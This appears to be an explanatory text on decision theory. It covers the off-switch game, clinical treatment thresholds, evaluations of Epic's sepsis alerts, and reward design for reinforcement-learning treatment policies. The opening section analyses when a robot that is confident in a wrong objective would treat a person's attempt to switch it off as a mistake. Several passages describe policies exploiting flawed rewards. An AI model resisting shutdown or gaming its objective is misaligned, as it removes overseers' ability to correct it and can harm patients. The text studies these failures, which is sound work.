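An earlier approach changed the robot's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. In their game, the robot has a reason to let the person decide and no reason to switch itself off.

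### Objections to the game

People make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by assuming that the person allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, so errors are rarer when more is at stake. With β = 5 and values of 10 and −10, the person decides wrongly about 12% of the time. The robot's choice then depends on how confident it is:

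| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 12% of the time | Robot's choice with the second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4.8 | Wait |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.3 | Act at once |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8.8 | Act at once |

At 95% confidence, the robot stops waiting once the person errs more than 5% of the time. At 100%, it stops waiting if there is any chance that the person will err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, and give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

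A robot that is confident and wrong is a more serious problem. If the designer forgot to account for interviews, the robot might be 99% sure that everyone wants coffee. It would then treat the person's attempt to stop it as a mistake, just when the off switch is most needed. The game therefore works only if the designer gives the robot enough doubt about its own objective, which is difficult for the same reason that listing every objective is difficult. Learning makes this harder, because a robot will have less doubt after studying Sam's preferences for a year.

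The person may also lack the necessary information. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the set-up so that chance first picks the value of the action, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. But someone watching a drinks robot leave the café may not know that an interview is taking place upstairs, so the robot can infer little from their silence about whether the trip is a good one.

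The game also assigns no penalty to waiting. If the robot is 99% sure that a delivery is welcome, acting at once has an expected value of 9.8, and waiting for a perfect decision has an expected value of 9.9. Asking would therefore be a bad choice if the interruption carried a penalty of more than 0.1 for Sam. But with an ordinary off switch, the robot doesn't have to ask before every trip. It can start the delivery and leave the switch working, which has almost no downside and still lets someone stop it. The game treats asking permission and leaving the switch alone as a single action, but an office robot usually only needs to leave the switch alone.

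Finally, the game assumes that the robot already aims at what the person wants. A robot whose only objective is "Sam has coffee" doesn't meet this condition, nor does one that maximises a success label or a video score. Uncertainty about the route or the weather won't change that, because the robot needs to be uncertain about the objective itself. For a drinks robot, the more dependable protection is a stop button that cuts motor power and that the software can't override.

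## Systems that advise on a single clinical decision

A clinical advisory system only makes suggestions, unlike a drinks robot, which acts by itself and so needs a stop button. The advisory system's designer has to decide when a suggestion is worth making. In the simplest case, the system advises on one decision, such as whether to start antibiotics now, and estimates the probability that the patient has sepsis.

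### When to treat

A 15% chance of sepsis may or may not be enough to justify treatment. That depends on how much treatment helps patients who have the disease and how much it harms those who don't. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this into a formula in a 1975 paper that *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* credits with bringing the idea of a threshold into medicine. In the notation of *The threshold model revisited*, the four possible outcomes have these utilities:

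- U₁: treatment, and the patient has the disease
- U₂: treatment, and the patient doesn't have it
- U₃: no treatment, and the patient has the disease
- U₄: no treatment, and the patient doesn't have it

If p is the probability of disease, the average utilities are:

- treat: pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂
- don't treat: pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄

Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease (U₁ − U₃), and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't (U₄ − U₂). Treating has the higher average when pB > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

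p > H / (H + B)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1, so the doctor should treat a patient with a 15% chance of sepsis. Ranking the four outcomes isn't enough to find this threshold, because it depends on the ratio of two differences in utility. The hospital can estimate these differences with methods such as the standard gamble.

Doctors already reason this way without the formula. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very likely. They want to be nearly certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

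### The trade-off behind an alert

The formula can also convert a threshold into a ratio of harms. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* calculates that, in diagnosing breast cancer from cell samples, a threshold of 0.05 implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, while a threshold of 0.3 implies that it is only about 2.3 times as bad. A hospital that sets an alert threshold therefore sets this ratio, even if nobody there has discussed it.

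A rule that appears neutral can hide an extreme ratio. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, at nine hospitals without showing clinicians its scores. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100. The researchers reported results at a threshold of 9, which best balanced *sensitivity* (the share of sepsis cases that the model flags) against *specificity* (the share of other patients that it does not flag).

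The usual way to balance sensitivity and specificity, Youden's index, maximises their sum. Only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis, so finding one more case raises sensitivity as much as 33 more false alarms lower specificity. The rule therefore treats a missed case as 33 times as bad as a false alarm. On a ward where 10% of patients have sepsis, it would treat a missed case as only 9 times as bad, although the harm to each patient might be the same.

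The model found 82% of cases at a cut-off score of 9 and 60% at a higher cut-off. The precision figures that Dutta and colleagues report for the two cut-offs imply that using the lower one adds about 18 false alarms for each extra case found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on H and B, so it can't be determined from any measure of accuracy.

### Net benefit

*Decision curve analysis*, which dates from 2006, uses the threshold to judge whether a model is worth using. *Decision curve analysis* defines the threshold probability, pₜ, as the lowest predicted probability at which a doctor or patient would choose the intervention. The *net benefit* is

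true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

where n is the number of patients. The last factor is the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of a true one.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the system flags 70 of them and 180 patients without it. At a threshold of 0.1, each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a detected case, so the net benefit is 0.07 − 0.18 ÷ 9 = 0.05. This is as good as finding 50 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Treating everyone gives 0.1 − 0.9 ÷ 9 = 0, and treating no one always gives 0.

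The best choice changes with the threshold:

| Threshold | Benefit ÷ harm | Net benefit of the system | Net benefit of treating everyone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49 | 0.066 | 0.082 | Treat everyone |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.061 | 0.053 | Use the system |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.050 | 0 | Use the system |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.025 | −0.125 | Use the system |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | −0.007 | −0.286 | Treat no one |

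A decision curve plots these values over a range of thresholds. The flagged group changes with the threshold, because the system flags everyone whose estimated probability exceeds it. The table keeps the group fixed, as a hospital does when it installs an alert with one cut-off.

### What net benefit leaves out

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* objects that the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. The method's defenders can reply that only the ratio of profit to loss matters, and that a curve shows the result for every reasonable ratio. In the example, the system is the best choice at any threshold between about 4% and 28%, so doctors whose thresholds differ within that range can still agree to use it.

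The same reply partly addresses differences between patients. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds, and the curve covers all of those thresholds. But this only helps the hospital decide whether to buy the system. Once the hospital sets a single cut-off, everyone gets the same threshold, including a patient who is unusually likely to be harmed by antibiotics.

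Staff fatigue is harder to include in the formula. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* allows costs to include money, psychological effects and lost opportunities, so a designer could add a nurse's wasted time to the harm of each false alarm. The formula would still give every false alarm the same weight, and the result would still be calculated as if staff acted on every alert. Suppose a lower cut-off finds 85 cases with 400 false alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, the net benefit rises from 0.061 to 0.064. If staff respond to only 80% of these more frequent alerts, the net benefit falls to 0.051, and the hospital would have done better with the original cut-off.

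The basic formula also assumes that the benefit of treatment doesn't depend on the probability of disease. *The threshold model revisited* considers cases where it does. In sepsis, for example, patients with the highest estimated risk may also be the sickest and gain the most from early treatment.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it against the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

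With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but only 33% of those with sepsis. About 12% of its alerts were correct. Using these alerts has a higher net benefit than either treating everyone or treating no one only if the treatment threshold is between about 5% and 12%. Alerts are supposed to help patients with sepsis whose doctors have not given antibiotics in time, and the model identified only 183 of these patients.

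Its *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63. Chance would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The training target was a poor proxy, as health costs were in Obermeyer and colleagues' study.

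A later test supported this explanation. When researchers used only data recorded before a doctor ordered a blood culture, the model gave higher scores to patients who developed sepsis just 53% of the time (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'*, 2024). An alert that mostly repeats what the doctor already suspects is unlikely to change what the doctor does.

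### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version outperformed the first at every site, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

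To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of cases at each one. The last column is calculated from their figures, with a treatment threshold of 0.1:

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 0.006 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 0.026 |
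| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 0.014 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 0.006 |

A hospital that copied its cut-off from another could end up with a very different trade-off between missed cases of sepsis and false alarms. The model separated patients with sepsis from other patients best at MetroHealth and worst at Michigan, but its net benefit was about the same at both. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, so there were fewer cases to find.

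These results may slightly overstate the model's performance. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before then, including 30% of the cases at Michigan. Clinicians could also see the alerts. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could have prompted those orders.

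Dutta and colleagues avoided the second problem by hiding the scores. The new version of the model had an AUROC of 0.89 under the definition of sepsis it was trained on, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other standard definitions. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 11% under the original definition to between 6% and 7% under the other two. The model still performed well when they used only scores from before the first antibiotics or blood culture. When they used only scores from before the first lactate test, another early sign that doctors suspect sepsis, its AUROC under the original definition fell to 0.75. The model had a positive net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms are given little weight.

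Epic's separate model for children did much worse. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports on a study of 166,943 emergency visits in New York. The model found 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, and only 3% of its alerts were correct. Among Black children, it found 22% of cases. Sepsis was so rare that a system that never gave an alert would have been right 99.9% of the time. TechTarget nonetheless describes the model's negative predictive value of 99% as reassuring, because a child without an alert almost certainly doesn't have sepsis.

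### Alert fatigue

Staff who see many false alarms start to ignore the alerts, which is called *alert fatigue*. Studies often understate this problem because they count each patient once, while Epic's model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of counting on the same 31,951 hospitalisations in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Counted by patient, the second version had an AUROC of 0.86 and about 6 false alerts for every true one. Counted by prediction, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. They attribute part of the difference to a bias in counting by patient. For patients with sepsis, that method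 uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores false alarms earlier in their stay.

Many hospitals mute further alerts for a few hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it substantially reduces the number of alerts, although it doesn't make them more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced later alerts that would have been correct. Their study is a preprint from one health system, which used a version that had not been trained on its own patients, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. A hospital should still check how many true alerts it would lose before turning muting on.

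### Whether alerts help patients

Accurate alerts are useful only if they change treatment for the better. Of 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three looked at what happened after hospitals introduced the alerts.

Results from randomised trials are encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes an American trial with 598 sepsis patients, in which an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a Thai trial, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%. In SCREEN, a larger trial that introduced electronic screening on hospital wards in stages, fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days with screening than without it, according to HealthDay's *Electronic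 Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024).

The evidence for the best-known commercial and university systems is weaker. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared TREWS, an early warning system from Johns Hopkins University. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports its developers' claim that it has cut deaths by nearly 20%, but the main study of its effects was not randomised. The main study of COMPOSER, a system from San Diego, was not randomised either. HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes* describes a before-and-after study in which sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points.

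*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint on Epic's model, reports that 1.21% of inpatients died after one health system switched the alerts on, compared with an expected 1.82%. Antibiotic use also fell. The drop in deaths looks too large to come from the alerts alone, and something else, such as the mix of patients, probably changed as well. Patients with sepsis accounted for about 46% of hospital deaths in Wong and colleagues' four systems. If the share was similar here, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly three quarters of sepsis deaths to reduce all deaths by a third.

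### A score, a ranked list or one recommendation

A score leaves the final trade-off to the doctor. Suppose a patient has a 12% chance of sepsis and the usual threshold for treatment is 10%, which assumes that treating a patient with sepsis does nine times as much good as unnecessary treatment does harm. If this patient's other illnesses make unnecessary treatment three times as harmful, the threshold rises to 3 ÷ (3 + 9) = 25%, and the doctor can decide to wait. Epic's sepsis score isn't a probability, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk, and a doctor needs to know what risk it corresponds to before comparing it with a threshold.

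The usefulness of a ranked list depends on what the software ranks by. A list of diagnoses might give viral infection 60%, dehydration 25% and sepsis 15%. Sepsis is the least likely of the three, but if its treatment threshold is 10%, the patient should get antibiotics. Ranking actions by average utility would avoid this confusion, but it still wouldn't show whether the first option is much better than the second or almost the same.

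A single recommendation is the quickest output to read but gives the doctor the least information. "Start antibiotics" would appear whether the chance of sepsis was 12% or 90%. If the benefit of treating a patient with sepsis is nine times the harm of treating one without it, treatment is better on average by 0.12 × 9 − 0.88 = 0.2 units of harm at 12%, and by 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 = 8 units at 90%. A doctor who sees only the recommendation can't tell that the decision at 12% is close, and so has less reason to question it.

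### How the FDA treats the three forms

In the United States, the form of the advice can affect whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes decision-support software that meets four criteria, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. One criterion is that the software supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. Another, described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

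Lists of options, ranked or not, typically meet the first of these criteria, according to the training organisation CITI Program. A single recommendation did not meet it under the previous guidance. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that critics accused the FDA of forcing developers to add artificial choices where clinical guidelines pointed to one best option.

Since January 2026, the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce its device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* points out that such software is still technically a regulated product. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't explain how developers should judge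 whether only one option is appropriate. That judgement can depend on the same trade-off as the treatment threshold. For the patient with a 12% chance of sepsis, repeating the tests in an hour may be as reasonable as starting antibiotics, so a lone recommendation to treat would be hard to defend.

A separate rule applies to scores. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established clinical data can stay outside the device category, but software that predicts imminent events can't. A sepsis alert that looks a few hours ahead therefore seems to count as a device, and presenting its output as a ranked list probably wouldn't change that.

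## Systems that recommend a course of treatment

A sepsis alert supports one decision, but doctors in intensive care adjust a patient's fluids and vasopressors every few hours, and each dose changes the condition that the next dose has to treat. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) contrasts programs that predict what will happen with programs that work out what to do. The second kind needs a reward function to score the whole course of treatment.

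### Why a series of doses needs a reward

Suppose a doctor can give a patient a large volume of fluid or a moderate one. The large volume restores normal blood pressure within four hours in 80% of patients, and the moderate one in 70%. But the large volume leaves 30% of patients with fluid on the lungs, compared with 10% for the moderate one. If 60% of patients with fluid on the lungs survive, and 90% of the others do, the survival rates are:

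- large volume: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 90% = 81%
- moderate volume: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90% = 87%

A program designed to achieve the best blood pressure at the next check would choose the large volume, while one designed to maximize survival would choose the moderate volume. Perera and colleagues say designers usually combine short-term rewards based on illness severity scores with long-term rewards based on survival or recovery time.

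The espresso robot learned from its own failures, but researchers can't let a program try out doses on patients. *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology* explains that they therefore train cancer-treatment programs on the records of past patients or on simulated patients. Sepsis researchers do the same, often with MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital.

### Learning from other doctors' decisions

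*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) first divides each patient's stay into four-hour steps and describes the patient's state with 48 variables. Fluids and vasopressors have five dose levels each, which gives 25 possible actions. The record of each step contains the patient's state, the doses and the next state, and the reward function assigns the step a number.

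The program uses many thousands of steps to estimate the total reward that follows each dose in each state, assuming the best doses afterwards. It then recommends the dose with the highest estimate. If few patients in a given condition received a certain dose, the estimate for that dose is mostly guesswork, and choosing the highest estimate favours guesses that are too high. Tan and colleagues use a common remedy, *conservative Q-learning*, which keeps the program close to doses that the records support.

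This remedy doesn't solve a second problem, which is that doctors give the sickest patients different treatment. Imagine that 2,000 patients received a high or a low dose of a drug, with these deaths:

| Dose | Severely ill | Mildly ill | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 450 of 900 (50%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 455 of 1,000 (45.5%) |
| Low | 70 of 100 (70%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

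The high dose works better in both groups, but a program that couldn't tell the groups apart would learn to give the low dose. Real records contain many signs of severity, but not everything a doctor notices at the bedside. In a 2026 review of reinforcement learning across healthcare, Zhao warns that cautious algorithms can't correct this kind of error, and that even millions of records may contain almost no evidence about a rare dose in a rare condition.

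Simulators are another way to avoid experimenting on patients. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) simulates sepsis patients by combining equations for the body's responses with a neural network trained on hospital records. The reward is based on organ function, with a penalty for using vasopressors. The simulator also tracks lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, as a separate safety measure. Doctors take measurements at irregular intervals, and a change over one hour means something different from the same change over six, so the simulator doesn't require fixed time steps. A program can practise on the simulated patients any number of times, but their responses are only the model's predictions.

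### Plus or minus 100

The best-known sepsis program is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It learned from intensive-care records to recommend fluids and vasopressors. Its reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with no intermediate rewards.

This reward is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it treats all survivors alike. Suppose two treatments have these results:

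| Treatment | Deaths | Survivors who need dialysis | Other survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| B | 19% | 25% | 56% |

The ±100 reward gives A a score of 80 − 20 = 60 and B a score of 81 − 19 = 62, so the program recommends B. For every 100 patients, B prevents one more death than A but leaves 20 more people dependent on dialysis.

Now suppose that survival on dialysis is worth 40 instead of 100:

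- A: 75 + 0.05 × 40 − 20 = 57
- B: 56 + 0.25 × 40 − 19 = 47

Treatment A is now clearly better. B is better only if survival on dialysis is worth more than 90, which corresponds to 0.95 on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. B is the right choice for a patient who would accept at most a 5% risk of death to avoid life on dialysis. Some patients would feel that way, but the designer assigned +100 to every survivor without asking them.

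Zhao recommends making this kind of check a main part of any study. If a small change in the reward leads to a very different policy, the researchers have found a problem with the specification, and they shouldn't just pick the version that scores best. Where people disagree about the trade-off, Zhao suggests reporting the outcomes separately instead of as one weighted total.

The ±100 reward also makes learning difficult. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEDR* that a strong patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. Because the reward arrives only at the end, a program can credit a harmful dose with a recovery that happened in spite of it, which they call "superstitious learning". More records help, but they will always contain the fewest examples of the sickest patients and the rarest doses.

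The designer also has to decide which deaths count. Xu and colleagues count only those that occur before the patient leaves intensive care. They argue that a program can't control a death 60 days after discharge, and that penalising it for one could teach it that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. But their rule gives the full reward even if the patient dies on an ordinary ward the next day, so a program could earn it by keeping patients alive just long enough to leave intensive care.

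### Rewarding changes in organ failure

Many researchers give the program earlier feedback by using the *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment* (SOFA). It grades each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 24, and higher scores are worse. The simplest reward is the fall in the SOFA score at each step. If a patient's score goes from 8 to 11 and then to 6, the rewards are −3 and +5.

These rewards always add up to the starting score minus the final score, which is 2 here. A reward made only of SOFA changes therefore gives the same total, −6, to a patient who starts at 8 and dies at 14 and to one who starts at 2, worsens to 8 and survives.

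Most designers therefore add a reward for survival. Tan and colleagues describe a typical mixture, which penalises rising lactate and organ failure that persists or gets worse, and adds a final reward for the outcome. The weights are hard to choose. Suppose each point of SOFA improvement earns 1, and the final reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death. A 5-point improvement then offsets a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the death rate. If the final reward is ±10 instead, it offsets a rise of 25 percentage points. Xu and colleagues complain that researchers choose these weights without systematic justification, and often make the final reward so large that the earlier ones hardly matter.

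A mixture can also contain a trap that is easy to miss. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues test for comparison uses NEWS2, a score from 0 to 20 for abnormal vital signs. At each step the program loses the score divided by 20. At the last step it gets −1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient survives. Consider two patients whose NEWS2 stays at 8, which loses 0.4 a step:

- dies at the third step: 2 × (−0.4) − 1 = −1.8
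- survives all 18 steps: 17 × (−0.4) + 0 = −6.8

The early death scores higher because it ends the penalties. A designer could prevent this by making the penalty for death larger than the total penalties a patient could accumulate by surviving.

### medR: a reward that a language model writes

Xu and colleagues propose medR, which uses a large language model to write the reward function. In the first stage, the model receives statistics about each measurement, including how often it is missing and how closely it relates to death and to treatment. The model picks the most useful measurements several times, a majority vote across these picks determines the list, and clinicians check it.

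In the second stage, the model writes computer code for a health score, Φ. The reward at each step is

R = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λC(action)

where γ is the discount factor, C is a charge for the doses and λ is its weight. The program therefore earns points for improving the patient's health, and loses some for every dose it uses to do so.

In the published example for sepsis, Φ includes scores for six items: SOFA, lactate, urine output, heart rate, blood pressure and the acid balance of the blood. An average blood pressure of 75 scores 1, and pressures of 57 and 93 both score about 0.61. Older readings count for less, because a normal heart rate from twelve hours ago is weak evidence of the patient's current condition. A six-hour-old reading has 37% of the weight of a fresh one, and a twelve-hour-old reading has 14%.

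Φ also halves every 48 hours, so that the program can't collect points by keeping a patient stable without improvement. Because the penalty for doses doesn't halve, a recovery on the third day can justify less treatment than the same recovery on the first, although the patient presumably values both. This seems a crude way to discourage delay.

Xu and colleagues use survival to choose among the candidate reward functions that the language model writes, but the reward itself contains no term for death. A good candidate must give higher totals to patients who survived with stable organ function, lower totals when measurements were out of date, and higher totals when patients improved on small doses. Software then picks the candidate with the best balance across the three tests.

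The formula for the first test gives a patient credit for each hour in which SOFA is close to its value on admission. As printed, it gives no credit for the hours after SOFA falls from 12 to 4, even though the patient has improved. The surrounding text mentions only increases in SOFA, so the researchers probably meant to withhold credit only for increases.

### How medR compared with the other rewards

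The sepsis experiment used the records of 7,501 patients. Xu and colleagues trained a policy on each reward and estimated how well it would have done if it had chosen the doses. They also checked how often each policy chose the same doses as the doctors of patients who survived:

| Reward | Estimated score (higher is better) | Same doses as the survivors' doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | −54.50 | – |
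| ±100 for survival | −45.34 | 25.4% |
| SOFA only | −13.12 | 27.5% |
| Mixture of organ function and survival | −17.73 | 27.5% |
| medR, with GPT-4 | −12.37 | 27.7% |

In the main result, medR scored 77.3% better than the doctors. The plain SOFA reward scored 75.9% better by the same calculation, and the two margins of error overlap. For sepsis, most of the gain over ±100 seems to come from giving feedback during treatment, which a designer can do without a language model.

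The structure that medR imposes on the language model seems to help. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 to write a reward function, the resulting policy scored −28.68. When they had another language model distribute credit among the steps of each stay, the policy scored −17.86. Xu and colleagues also tested medR on ventilator settings and dialysis doses. It scored best on both, but the margins of error for dialysis were too wide for the differences to mean much.

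A more basic reason for caution is that the researchers compared the policies using a reward function written by DeepSeek-R1, another language model. The table therefore shows that medR's policy scores well against a language model's standard for good treatment, but not that more patients would live. Agreement with the doctors isn't a much better test, since a policy that improved on their decisions would sometimes have to disagree with them.

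### A number for death in cancer trials

Cancer researchers had argued about numbers like these before the AI Clinician existed. In 2009, Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng designed a reward for simulated cancer trials that assigned a numerical value to death. Fürnkranz and colleagues responded in 2012 with a method that learns from comparisons between courses of treatment, so nobody has to choose that value. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) cites work on both approaches.

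Both approaches have familiar weaknesses. Enough improvement in other outcomes can outweigh any finite penalty for death, and a ranking doesn't show how much worse death is than those outcomes.

A designer can also put a number on death without noticing. Maass and Kim (2017), in *A Markov decision process approach to optimizing cancer therapy using multiple modalities*, model a patient with two scales from 0 to 10, one for side effects and one for the tumour. On either scale, 0 is best and 10 means death. Their main example scores the patient at the end of treatment as

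½ × (100 − side effects²) + ½ × (100 − tumour²)

A patient whose tumour has gone but who dies of side effects scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50. A living patient at level 8 on both scales scores only 36.

This can change the treatment. Suppose a patient has side effects at level 9 and a tumour at level 8, with one period of treatment left. In Maass and Kim's example, a standard treatment has a 60% chance of shrinking the tumour by one level and a 40% chance of making the side effects one level worse, which would kill this patient. Stopping treatment has a 60% chance of easing the side effects by one level and a 70% chance of letting the tumour grow by one. The expected scores are:

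| Option | Chance of death in this period | Score with the published reward | Score if every death counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 40% | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| Stop treatment | 0% | 26.7 | 26.7 |

The program treats the patient under the published reward because that reward gives points for a smaller tumour even if the patient dies of side effects. If every death scores 0 instead, the program stops treating the patient.

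Maass and Kim present their numbers as illustrations and say that their model works with any reward that never gives a lower score to a patient who is better on one scale and no worse on the other. Their reward meets this condition, so a designer also needs to check the scores of the worst outcomes. The model also ignores what happens after the last period, when an untreated tumour might kill the patient anyway.

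Some recent work takes the weights from patients. In *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026), each patient answers a questionnaire at every stage of treatment, and the answers set a weight w between 0 and 1. The reward is w times the treatment's effectiveness plus 1 − w times its score for side effects. Suppose treatment X scores 0.8 for effectiveness and 0.4 for side effects, where higher means milder, and treatment Y scores 0.6 and 0.7. X has the higher reward when w is above 0.6, so a patient with a weight of 0.75 should have X (0.70 against 0.625), and one with a weight of 0.4 should have Y (0.66 against 0.56). A patient exhausted by the first round of treatment can change the weight before the second.

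### Turning discharge summaries into grades

A sepsis patient on a ventilator can't fill in a questionnaire, so Tan and colleagues looked for preferences in the summaries doctors already write when a patient leaves hospital or dies. These describe how the patient responded to treatment, what went wrong and how far the patient recovered. A record of whether the patient survived leaves out most of this information.

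The researchers gave each summary to the language model GPT-OSS-120B, along with the patient's initial SOFA score, length of stay in intensive care, and dialysis status on arrival and departure. The model graded the stay:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting damage, or close to death |
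| 4 | Survived with a partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with a good recovery |

Under the instructions, a patient who starts dialysis in hospital and still needs it at discharge should usually get grade 3. A patient who needed dialysis before arriving shouldn't get a worse grade for it, and one who needed it only temporarily has made a partial recovery.

Other instructions are more debatable, such as the one that counts a move to hospice care, or a decision not to escalate treatment, as strong evidence for grade 3. Either can mean that treatment failed, but for some patients it is what they asked for.

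The model also scored each summary's relevance from 0 to 1, based on how much the summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis. In a published example, a patient needed vasopressors briefly, received two stents for heart disease and went home. The model gave the stay a grade of 4 and a relevance of 0.82.

Three clinicians graded 150 summaries using the same scale. On average, the model gave the same grade as a clinician 72.2% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 73.6% of the time. Grades were within one step of each other 98.9% of the time for the model and a clinician, and 99.8% for two clinicians. Exact agreement was lower for relevance, at 48.7% between the model and a clinician and 51.8% between two clinicians.

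The model therefore seems to apply the scale about as well as a clinician does. The check doesn't show whether the scale itself is good, because the clinicians had to use it too. All three clinicians were co-authors of the study. The treating doctors' view of their own work also affects the grade, because a summary records the outcome as they saw it.

### Where the ranks become magnitudes

The grades are a ranking, but the program needs a reward at each step. Tan and colleagues paired stays with different grades and trained a neural network to give the better stay in each pair a higher total. They started from the Bradley–Terry model and made two additions. For a pair whose grades differ by Δ, the network tries to minimise

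Δ × η₁ × η₂ × log(1 + exp(m₀ + αΔ − (R₁ − R₂)))

where η₁ and η₂ are the relevance scores of the two summaries, R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the better and worse stays, and m₀ and α are constants. The Δ at the front gives pairs with a larger difference more influence. The αΔ inside the formula asks for a larger gap between their rewards.

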